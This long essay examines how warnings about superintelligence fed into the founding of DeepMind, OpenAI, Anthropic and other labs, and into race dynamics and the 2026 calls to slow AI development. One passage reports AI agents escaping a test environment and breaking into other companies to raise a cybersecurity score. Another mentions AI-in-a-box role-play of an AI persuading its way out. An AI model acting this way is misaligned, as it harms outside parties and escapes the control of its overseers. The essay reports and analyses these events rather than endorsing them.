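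Altman himself added the claim about Google, and he gave no reason for it in the email. He could have argued that a company that answers to shareholders might keep the benefits or be less careful for the sake of profit, which is a reasonable worry. But one of DeepMind's co-founders had named AI as the greatest risk of the century, and the company had asked for an oversight committee as part of its sale to Google, so it isn't obvious that a new group would be more careful.

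The last premise conflicts with the warnings. In Bostrom's game, a race becomes more dangerous as the number of teams grows and as the teams become more equal in ability. A new team that recruits from the same few dozen researchers adds a competitor and narrows the gap in ability. A founder could reply that a more careful team might win and then use its lead to be safe. But that team would have to win without giving up the precautions that slow it down, and the email contains no explanation of how it could.

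Bostrom had used the atomic bomb as an example of people hurrying because of a rival who turned out not to be close. Hassabis, however, liked comparing DeepMind to the Manhattan Project. He told Mallaby that Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing the road outside what later became DeepMind's first office, and that this was perfect "because we are the new Manhattan Project".

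Altman's plan kept some of Bostrom's recommendations. Bostrom had proposed that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and Altman wanted the technology to belong to the world. In an email on 24 June, Altman added that safety "should be a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, govern the project and decide how to use the technology when the answer was not obvious. Altman had also been preparing a letter calling for regulation, and he now suggested that they "wait for this to get going" before he released it. He expected more people to support the letter once the project was public. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

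### "Should AI Be Open?"

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 and told interviewers that they would share their research. Six days later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the essay "Should AI Be Open?". He argued that if everyone has access to the best designs, somebody will always be willing to run a powerful system before it is safe, so the most careless person determines when one is first run.

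Bostrom's game supports a similar conclusion, because teams that share their designs are closer in ability. A leader that keeps its methods secret can at least use some of its lead to work on safety.

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published message sent Musk a link to the essay. The sender wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". The sender also said there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and asked how Musk would answer them.

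Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He fairly summarised the objection that if takeoff is fast and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He did not dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

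This is a decent answer to Alexander's objection, since publishing early research does little harm if dangerous systems are far away and the company actually stops in time. OpenAI also didn't keep the idea entirely private. In a reply he drafted to a *Wired* fact-checker in March, co-founder Greg Brockman said that sharing everything might not be best in the long run.

But the sender had asked more broadly whether OpenAI's approach might make the world less safe, and Sutskever addressed only the part about openness. Without openness, OpenAI would become a second secretive project, and its claim to be safer than DeepMind would depend much more on the character of the people running it. Nobody in the published exchange defends that claim.

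### From a dangerous machine to a dangerous owner

Musk's emails over the next few weeks were mostly about DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he wrote that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Three days later, while approving higher pay offers for researchers, he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

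The danger in these emails is that Hassabis will succeed, whereas the main danger in the warnings was that whoever succeeded would build something nobody could control. Someone afraid of an uncontrollable machine has a reason to slow everyone down, including himself, but someone afraid that a rival will control the machine has a reason to hurry. In April Musk told an aide that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why he and his colleagues had created OpenAI.

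Musk's fear of a dangerous owner had some basis. Bostrom had written about a project that might dominate the world, and Hassabis did favour a single project. Both men could find support in Bostrom's book, but Hassabis concluded that one careful group should be far ahead, while Musk concluded that nobody should be. Hassabis felt betrayed when OpenAI appeared, because Musk had attended a meeting of DeepMind's oversight committee and heard its plans.

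The two fears also overlap. Musk had argued with Larry Page at a party and reacted strongly when Page said it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. An owner who doesn't mind if machines replace people is likely to spend less on controlling them, so someone who began by fearing extinction could sensibly have worried about Page. That reasoning applies less easily to Hassabis, who took the risk seriously. Yet Musk called him an evil genius, partly on the grounds that he had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

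Distributing AI more widely helps more against people who would misuse it than against AI that nobody can control. Brockman's draft for *Wired* argued that many agents with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". This may work if the bad actor is a person with an obedient AI. If nobody knows how to make AIs obedient, wider distribution increases the number of AIs that might be dangerous.

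In September 2017 the founders began to fear the same thing of one another, while negotiating over a for-profit company in which Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his concern about Hassabis creating one, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk refused to continue the discussion and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018. That December he told his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant and that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis". An earlier release had blacked out the name, which The Tech Emails Files gives in full.

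The original fear persisted. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. But he listed this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". In the same email he proposed a huge data centre and growth from about 100 employees to 900 in two years. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

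### Ambition, money and the trial

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit he had paid for. The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims on 18 May. Musk said he would appeal.

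The court therefore did not decide who had been telling the truth about OpenAI's purpose. Even if Musk had sued in time, its decision might not have explained why OpenAI was founded. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* points out that the main legal question was how far a nonprofit can restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Whether a founder kept such a commitment would not necessarily show whether he had made it sincerely or for selfish reasons.

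Altman testified that OpenAI was founded partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". He had an obvious interest in saying this, because it made Musk's demand for control look like the real betrayal. But it matches what Musk himself wrote in April 2016 and what Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017. It fits the first email less well, because that email named Google, not a person.

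Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that he doubted anybody really believed the people involved were acting out of love for humanity. "It's power", he said. His institute had organised the Puerto Rico meeting, so he had followed events from the beginning. But most of the evidence for his view comes from later years. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model that people could run at home, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded", according to trial documents quoted by Willison. By then he saw openness partly as a way to keep competitors out, but the email is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2015.

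Money was probably a weak motive for the researchers at first. OpenAI initially offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, although one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. By 2017, money had become a stronger motive. In their letter to Musk and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't objected sooner to Musk's control. People rarely admit this in writing, so the letter is strong evidence. Brockman testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

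Musk's view of the nonprofit is less clear. OpenAI points out that he questioned the structure in November 2015 and suggested an ordinary company, but his full sentence proposed a company "with a parallel nonprofit". He complained that paying staff partly in YC stock would confuse their incentives.

It is easier to find evidence that the founders were ambitious from the beginning. Hinton called Hassabis the only person he had met who was more competitive than himself, and Mallaby thinks that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and complained that his stated reasons had changed.

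Curiosity can also keep researchers working on AI even when they fully understand the danger. Mallaby describes a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

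A person who wants to build AGI out of ambition or curiosity may also sincerely fear it, and the fear gives him a respectable reason to do what he already wanted. Mallaby says that every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. A fear they all professed explains why they chose to build AI only if similar people without it would have chosen differently.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

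In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was in a position to know, but he was also teasing a prominent critic who wanted work like OpenAI's to stop. Crediting that critic with the company's existence was a way to embarrass him, so the tweet is weak evidence unless other sources support it.

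The sources support the claim about DeepMind best, since both Hagey and the retelling of Mallaby describe Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel. Hagey also offers some support for his wider influence. According to The Decoder, she reports that Thiel warned Altman over dinner in 2023 that "Eliezer has programmed half the people in your company" to believe in the dangers of AI. Thiel was complaining and surely exaggerating, but he had known Yudkowsky for years and had no reason to flatter him.

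The claim about OpenAI's founding has the least direct support. None of the published emails from 2015 mentions Yudkowsky. Altman's blog posts do have some connection to him. The head of Yudkowsky's institute read the drafts, and Altman refers to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which Yudkowsky had played an AI trying to talk a person into releasing it. But the posts argue for regulation, and the idea of starting a new lab appears only in the email about Google.

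Yudkowsky's larger contribution to OpenAI may have been helping DeepMind find its first investor. Hagey writes that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress helped lead to OpenAI. In his email, Altman pitched a new lab as a way to beat DeepMind, and Musk turned to that plan after failing to buy DeepMind himself.

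## Did the warnings speed up AI, and is building it a misreading of them?

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) contains the messages in which Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explained why they were closing a Berkeley office for people who worked on existential risk. Habryka no longer trusted that helping those people did good. He wrote that ideas about AI alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), along with effective altruism and the rationality community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, had "played a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs", by which he meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought this had brought AGI closer.

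Habryka had spent almost ten years building this community, so he had little to gain from saying it had done harm. But he was disillusioned and writing soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. He felt "quite uncertain" whether the world would be better without the labs. He had also admitted that some of his gloom might come from watching his social circle become more professional.

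The economist Tyler Cowen, who welcomes faster progress, agreed with Habryka about the influence. In the Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, he wrote that the "Doomsters" were in effect "the greatest accelerationists" and argued that nobody can separate an interest in funding AI safety from AI progress.

Yudkowsky judges OpenAI more harshly. Markowitz writes in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that Yudkowsky "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive" on the day OpenAI launched. Yudkowsky later wrote that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He objected less to speed than to the loss of cooperation, which he thought had been starting to develop until Musk turned the subject into a quarrel over who would own the technology. The Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015 gives this view some support, but Musk had already tried to buy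 DeepMind by then, so the quarrel was older than OpenAI.

The warnings might have led people to found labs that otherwise would not exist, made powerful AI arrive sooner, or changed how carefully people build it. Evidence for one of these effects can be poor evidence for another. Without the warnings, a lab that would have been founded anyway might have been founded three years later, and a lab founded early might be more careful than the one that would have taken its place.

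### Would the labs exist without the warnings?

The case is strongest for Anthropic. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, after disputes with Altman that were partly about safety. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, thinks they also wanted more control over AI for themselves. Even so, people who worried about AI supplied much of the early money. Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round of $124 million in 2021, and FTX put in about $500 million the next year. Tallinn has since said he was glad of the company's focus on safety, but that another lab also meant proliferation.

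The warnings affected OpenAI mostly through Musk, whose fear of AI brought the project money and attention. Altman already wanted to build AGI and might have found another backer. Some of the founders talked at a conference about AI risk, but that doesn't show that OpenAI would not exist without the conference. People worried about AI risk did support OpenAI once it existed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a great deal of work on AI risk, gave it $30 million, not far short of what Musk gave in total.

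DeepMind's founders had their ambition before they had investors, but their first round of funding could easily have fallen through. Thiel's money came through people concerned about superintelligence, although he probably didn't invest for their reasons. Tallinn did, but he invested later.

Rivals to DeepMind might well have appeared whatever Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written. AI was always going to be valuable, and valuable technologies attract competitors in a market economy. Founders also tend to think well of themselves, and one who wanted to compete with Google could have said he was preventing a monopoly. Musk might have funded that too. This is plausible, so fear of extinction was probably not the only thing that could have produced a second AGI company. But people who make this argument usually allow that the rivals might have come later without the warnings, and Habryka's main claim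 was that AI came sooner because of them.

### How much sooner did AI arrive?

The best evidence that the warnings sped up AI comes from the work of worried researchers at OpenAI. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says that members of its founding team developed scaling laws in 2019, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves as it grows and trains on more data. Partly because of these results, the same team led the effort to train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

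According to Hao, Amodei first wanted larger language models because he was testing ways to teach AI human preferences, and small models could not hold a meaningful conversation about values. Later he argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so it would have time to make the model safe while rivals caught up. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Many of his colleagues were sceptical, and some preferred to scale up more gradually.

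In this case the fear seems to have directly affected the timing, because Amodei used safety as a reason to hurry. The plan also failed to achieve its own aim. OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, and DeepMind's leaders responded by putting more resources into language models. Google's leaders held back until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which suggests that no one else was about to introduce large language models that same year.

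But Amodei did not do this alone. Alec Radford had built the first GPT model, using a design Google had published. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scale, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project he could. Without the people who feared AI, OpenAI would probably still have trained something like GPT-3, but later and at a smaller size. One critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but nobody has a good way to check that estimate.

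Some safety research also made AI easier to sell. In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. Habryka guesses that the method removed an obstacle to commercial use and caused a huge rise in investment. But any company that wanted to sell a chatbot had to stop it from insulting customers, so it would have looked for such a method anyway.

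People who worry about AI are a small part of the field, and participants in a 2026 forum exchange disagreed about how much they had sped it up. One side argued that this group had done a small share of all work on AI capabilities but a much larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously, because most researchers did not. The other side replied that founding an AGI company should itself count as capabilities work, which would make the group's share of the last decade's progress very large.

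Suppose, with made-up numbers, that worried people did 2% of all capabilities work and 40% of the work aimed at AGI. Which share matters depends on what was holding AGI back. Removing those people would have changed little if progress came from thousands of ordinary improvements in chips and algorithms, but it could have delayed progress by years if that progress depended on a few groups willing to bet on scale before anyone else. GPT-3 looks more like the result of an early bet on scale than of many ordinary improvements.

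Habryka thinks people who spend all day thinking about AGI are better at building it, but he concedes that people who take strange ideas seriously may simply be better researchers. Such people might have worked on AGI even if they had heard about it without a warning.

The exchange also covered whether the effect continues. One argument was that nearly every AI researcher has now heard of AGI, so persuading one more friend to work on safety should accelerate AGI much less than in 2015. The objection was that many researchers talk about AGI because it has become respectable, and still don't think hard about what comes next. On this view, Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously than their rivals did.

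Even if worried people did bring AI forward, an earlier start need not mean less time to prepare. If researchers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper, somebody can later train a far larger model all at once, which is called hardware overhang. Christiano thinks in hindsight that this was a real danger, and guesses that avoiding it did more good than all the extra direct safety work that slower progress would have allowed. He helped invent the training method that critics blame, so he has a stake in the answer. His argument also leaves out that chipmakers produce more chips when AI companies buy them, so starting early adds to the hardware as well as using it up.

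### Are the labs more careful?

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant mainly to get a seat on its board and make it more careful. Holden Karnofsky, who took the seat, said in 2023 that faster AI development was bad, other things being equal, but that OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He is not a neutral judge, because he recommended the grant and is married to Daniela Amodei.

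Defenders of the grant argue that it would have been well worth making if it made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment and the race only 0.001% faster. But one person who made roughly that case also thought that the people who went to work at OpenAI for altruistic reasons had brought AGI forward by between six months and three years, a much larger effect than that of the money itself.

The board's power turned out to be weak. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned. The directors did not say they were acting to prevent a dangerous AI, so the episode doesn't settle whether they could have stopped one. It did show that OpenAI's staff, investors and chief executive could together overrule the people who formally controlled the company.

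### Anthropic's argument for building AI

Anthropic's founders knew most of this history, having lived through it, and they started another frontier lab anyway. The company has called this a "calculated bet". In a passage that a critical Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quotes at length, it reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others. Together with its *Core views*, this gives an argument with four premises:

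1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not a careful company builds it.
2. Important safety research needs access to the most capable models.
3. A careful company at the frontier will stay careful, and will make others more careful too.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm from adding a strong competitor.

The first premise, that AI is coming regardless, is true of any one company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would carry on. It is less clearly true of all the companies together, which could slow down if they agreed to or if governments made them. Each careful person who acts on the premise also makes it a little more true. It was weaker in 2021 than it is now. Few organisations were then willing to spend heavily on language models, and Anthropic's founders had done as much as almost anyone to show that the spending would pay off.

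Anthropic gives several reasons for the second premise. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. If large models are dangerous, somebody will have to demonstrate it on large models. The sparrows had the same problem, since they had no owl to practise on. This is a serious objection to the view that theorists could have solved control in advance.

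But the timing is awkward for Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had seen little sense in proposals to pause AI in 2023. He wrote that the question then was "what would you do with the extra time?", and compared studying alignment in the models of those days to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Yet in 2023 the company published its *Core views*, which gave the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. If those models could teach researchers so little, studying them could not have justified much acceleration. Amodei could reply that a company has to be at the frontier early to be there when the models become worth studying. But that only justifies gaining a position to use later, so the bet depends on what the company does with it.

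Studying a frontier model also doesn't require owning one. Amodei himself now wants outside evaluators to have the same kind of access to AI companies that employees have. If governments had required such access in 2021, a safety researcher could have studied the best models without starting a competitor. No government did, so this objection is stronger against the argument as a permanent justification than against the decision to start a company at the time.

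The third premise attracted the most doubt from the beginning. Habryka summarised the plan as being the good guys, doing a lot of capabilities research, and then somehow being more reasonable than everyone else when it mattered. He said the plan relied on trust in the company's leaders, and without it amounted to "adding another player to an AI arms race". Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objected that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and employees would all gain enormously by going faster, so a claim that they would resist needed a long defence. A month after the *Core views* appeared, a leaked pitch to investors described a plan to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

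In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains more fully how Anthropic is supposed to improve its rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. It should work best for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety policy. A rival will be slower to give up six months of progress to win back recruits.

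Other companies' policies offer some outside evidence too. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, and by May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar frameworks. Governments and independent evaluators were also asking for such frameworks, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit.

Anthropic has never denied the harm in the fourth premise. Its *Core views* mention a "difficult trade-off" between falling behind and speeding up dangerous technology, and in 2022 the company used the first version of its model Claude for research instead of releasing it. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. It may, but the harm consists mostly of things competitors did sooner because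 of Anthropic, and those are much harder to see than what Anthropic did itself.

None of this looks like a misreading of Bostrom. Anthropic accepts his central claim, saying that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to behave well. It also keeps a version of his main qualification. Its *Core views* states that if safety proves to be essentially unsolvable, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and the company's job would be to sound the alarm. But Anthropic changes the order of work. Bostrom wanted a method of control before anyone built the system, while Anthropic expects to find the method by building a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last.

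That is a disagreement about how safety research works, and Anthropic may be right about it. But if the company is wrong, it could find out too late because, by its own account, the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Yudkowsky warned in 2006 about people who conclude too early that they understand AI, and a long run of well-behaved models is the kind of evidence that would lead them to do so. If the bet fails, it will be a case of perverse uptake by people who understood the idea well.

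### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Other founders have also given safety as their reason and built quite different companies. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence. It planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. This addresses Matuschak's worry about incentives better than Anthropic does, at least while investors are patient. By April 2025 they valued the company at about $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. But a company that sells nothing and publishes little gives its rivals few good practices to copy. It therefore relies much more on reaching superintelligence first, or close enough to first to make a difference.

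Musk registered xAI in March 2023, about two weeks before the publication of an open letter he signed calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said the safest AI would be as curious as possible about the universe, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This is a weaker response to the warnings than Anthropic's or Sutskever's, because Bostrom's argument applies to curiosity as much as to any other goal. A curious machine might find people interesting and still prefer to turn most of the planet into instruments for studying the rest of the universe.

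OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and Musk came to distrust OpenAI after helping to found it. Each could argue that a more careful company should be at the frontier, but they cannot all be more careful than one another. Bostrom and two colleagues described the general problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take a step alone, and each judges separately whether it would do good, the step will happen even if only one group mistakenly decides to take it. The groups that start labs will therefore tend to be those most confident in their own judgement. A founder who knows this should want more evidence than her own sincere belief that she would be careful.

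### Has a place at the frontier led to restraint?

The bet faced its first serious test in 2026. In June, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly pursued modest policies, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He said these policies were not enough but had seemed like all that was possible.

The next month OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman paused model training and later said that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

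A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* compares the request to asking for working brakes, and notes that the signatories disagree with one another.

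The signatures offer some support for Anthropic's view of itself. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The employee totals are rough because they came from LinkedIn, and signing is easier when the chief executive has signed, as Anthropic's Amodei did. Sutskever also signed. Mowshowitz found xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

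The text of the statement is less encouraging, because it says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Here people who work for the competitors are describing the situation in Bostrom's game, and many of them work for companies that promised to be different. Nate Soares of MIRI thought even this wording was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about a bridge's safety as sharply as they disagree about whether AI will destroy civilisation, the authorities would close the bridge immediately.

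In September Amodei went further and called for the companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and he feared that a more capable version of the agents that escaped from OpenAI could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies set common limits on the pace, and that they then seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies soon added their support.

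On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would, among other things, make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, and some critics accused him of trying to write rules that would suit his own company. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, but his proposed law would require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The company also postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building it, from November until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that the company was moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

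Whether six weeks is substantial depends on how fast the models are improving. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to, that the company produces a new one every 120 days, and that all progress stops during each waiting period. A 14-day wait would then lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and the proposed law would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. A 120-day wait would be needed to bring progress back to its old pace. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

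The position has produced some restraint, and Anthropic accepted part of it before its rivals had to. This seems to have done the company little harm so far. Investors apparently did not mind, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The larger effect, if there is one, will come through law. Congress will find it harder to dismiss a leading AI company that asks for limits on itself than a philosopher who asks for the same limits, which is roughly what Anthropic's founders hoped. But companies like Anthropic have also given Congress more to limit by pushing so hard to lead.

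Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. If the companies agreed on a common limit, they would need a way to measure how capable a model is. A score for how well a model predicts text would be simple to compute but easy to game. A lab could stay under the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

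## How did a warning against racing become an argument for racing?

The race game in *Superintelligence* comes from a technical report that Bostrom wrote with two colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines which conditions make a race to build AI more dangerous, and recommends that rivals build trust and merge their projects. In 2024, a US commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI.

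These recommendations are nearly opposite, but both can follow from the belief that whoever builds very powerful AI first will gain an enormous advantage.

### The 2013 model

In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with precautions.

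Armstrong and colleagues also vary how much the teams dislike each other, which they call enmity, or e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. It doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both begin with total safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 0.01 chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so each team has a reason to cut safety.

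As both teams cut their precautions, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. Once safety has fallen to 0.5, another cut of 0.01 gains a team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and costs it 0.005, so both teams stop there. The general formula, when nobody knows anyone's capability, is

s = µ / (e × n),

or total safety if that comes to 1 or more.

The chance of disaster in this example is therefore 50%. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25. Both would have had 0.5 if they had kept total safety, but neither can achieve this by being careful alone. With five such teams, the risk rises to 80%, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be. Halving the enmity between the original two teams removes the risk.

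Information makes the race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. If the two teams in the example know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The more capable team always wins in this version, but if it took too many precautions, its rival would find it worthwhile to overtake it. The most safety it can afford is

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead over the second team and s again cannot exceed 1. With e equal to 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.3. Two random teams are a third apart on average, so the winner's average safety is also a third.

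Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. A weak team is less likely to win when it has many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change the importance of capability, which depends mostly on the technology. They had more hope of reducing enmity by having teams share discoveries or agree on common aims, and summed this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs".

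The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. Every team makes a single choice, knows exactly how its precautions affect the risk, and dislikes all its rivals equally. Some later models leave more room for restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer that is always safe earns 59 points on average against another that is always safe. If it switches to always being unsafe, it earns 121.6 points, unless a disaster wipes out those points. Switching therefore raises its expected score only if the chance of disaster is below about 51%. Above about 92%, being safe gives a higher expected score even against an unsafe rival. Between those figures, two safe developers will stay safe and two unsafe ones will stay unsafe.

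*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. This model also has a middle range in which both racing and restraint are stable. Faster safety progress favours restraint, but the firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly could.

### How the same premise supports winning

Someone who accepts that the first powerful AI will bring an enormous advantage can conclude either that nobody should race or that her own side has to win. To reach the second conclusion, she must also believe that her rivals will not agree to stop, that their victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and that her side can get far enough ahead to be careful.

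The 2013 model gives some support to the last of these beliefs, and an advocate of racing could quote the result accurately. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety rises with its lead, so a team that is 0.9 ahead can be three times as safe as one that is 0.3 ahead.

But in the model, each team's capability is random, and a team can speed up only by dropping precautions. The model therefore can't show whether a government would widen its lead by spending more, since its rival might spend more too. Trying to win may also make the rival more hostile. Suppose a country increases its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raises enmity on both sides from 0.6 to 0.8. Its safety level stays at 0.5. If enmity rises to 1 instead, its safety level falls to 0.4, and the country is in more danger than before it widened its lead.

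Three groups in the United States promoted race framing, the idea that AI development is a contest with a finish line that one side must reach first. Defence planners feared China's military power, and companies wanted government contracts or fewer rules. Some people who worried about superintelligence wanted the more careful side to build it first, but others had talked about a race with China before they did.

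### Defence planners and companies, 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military.

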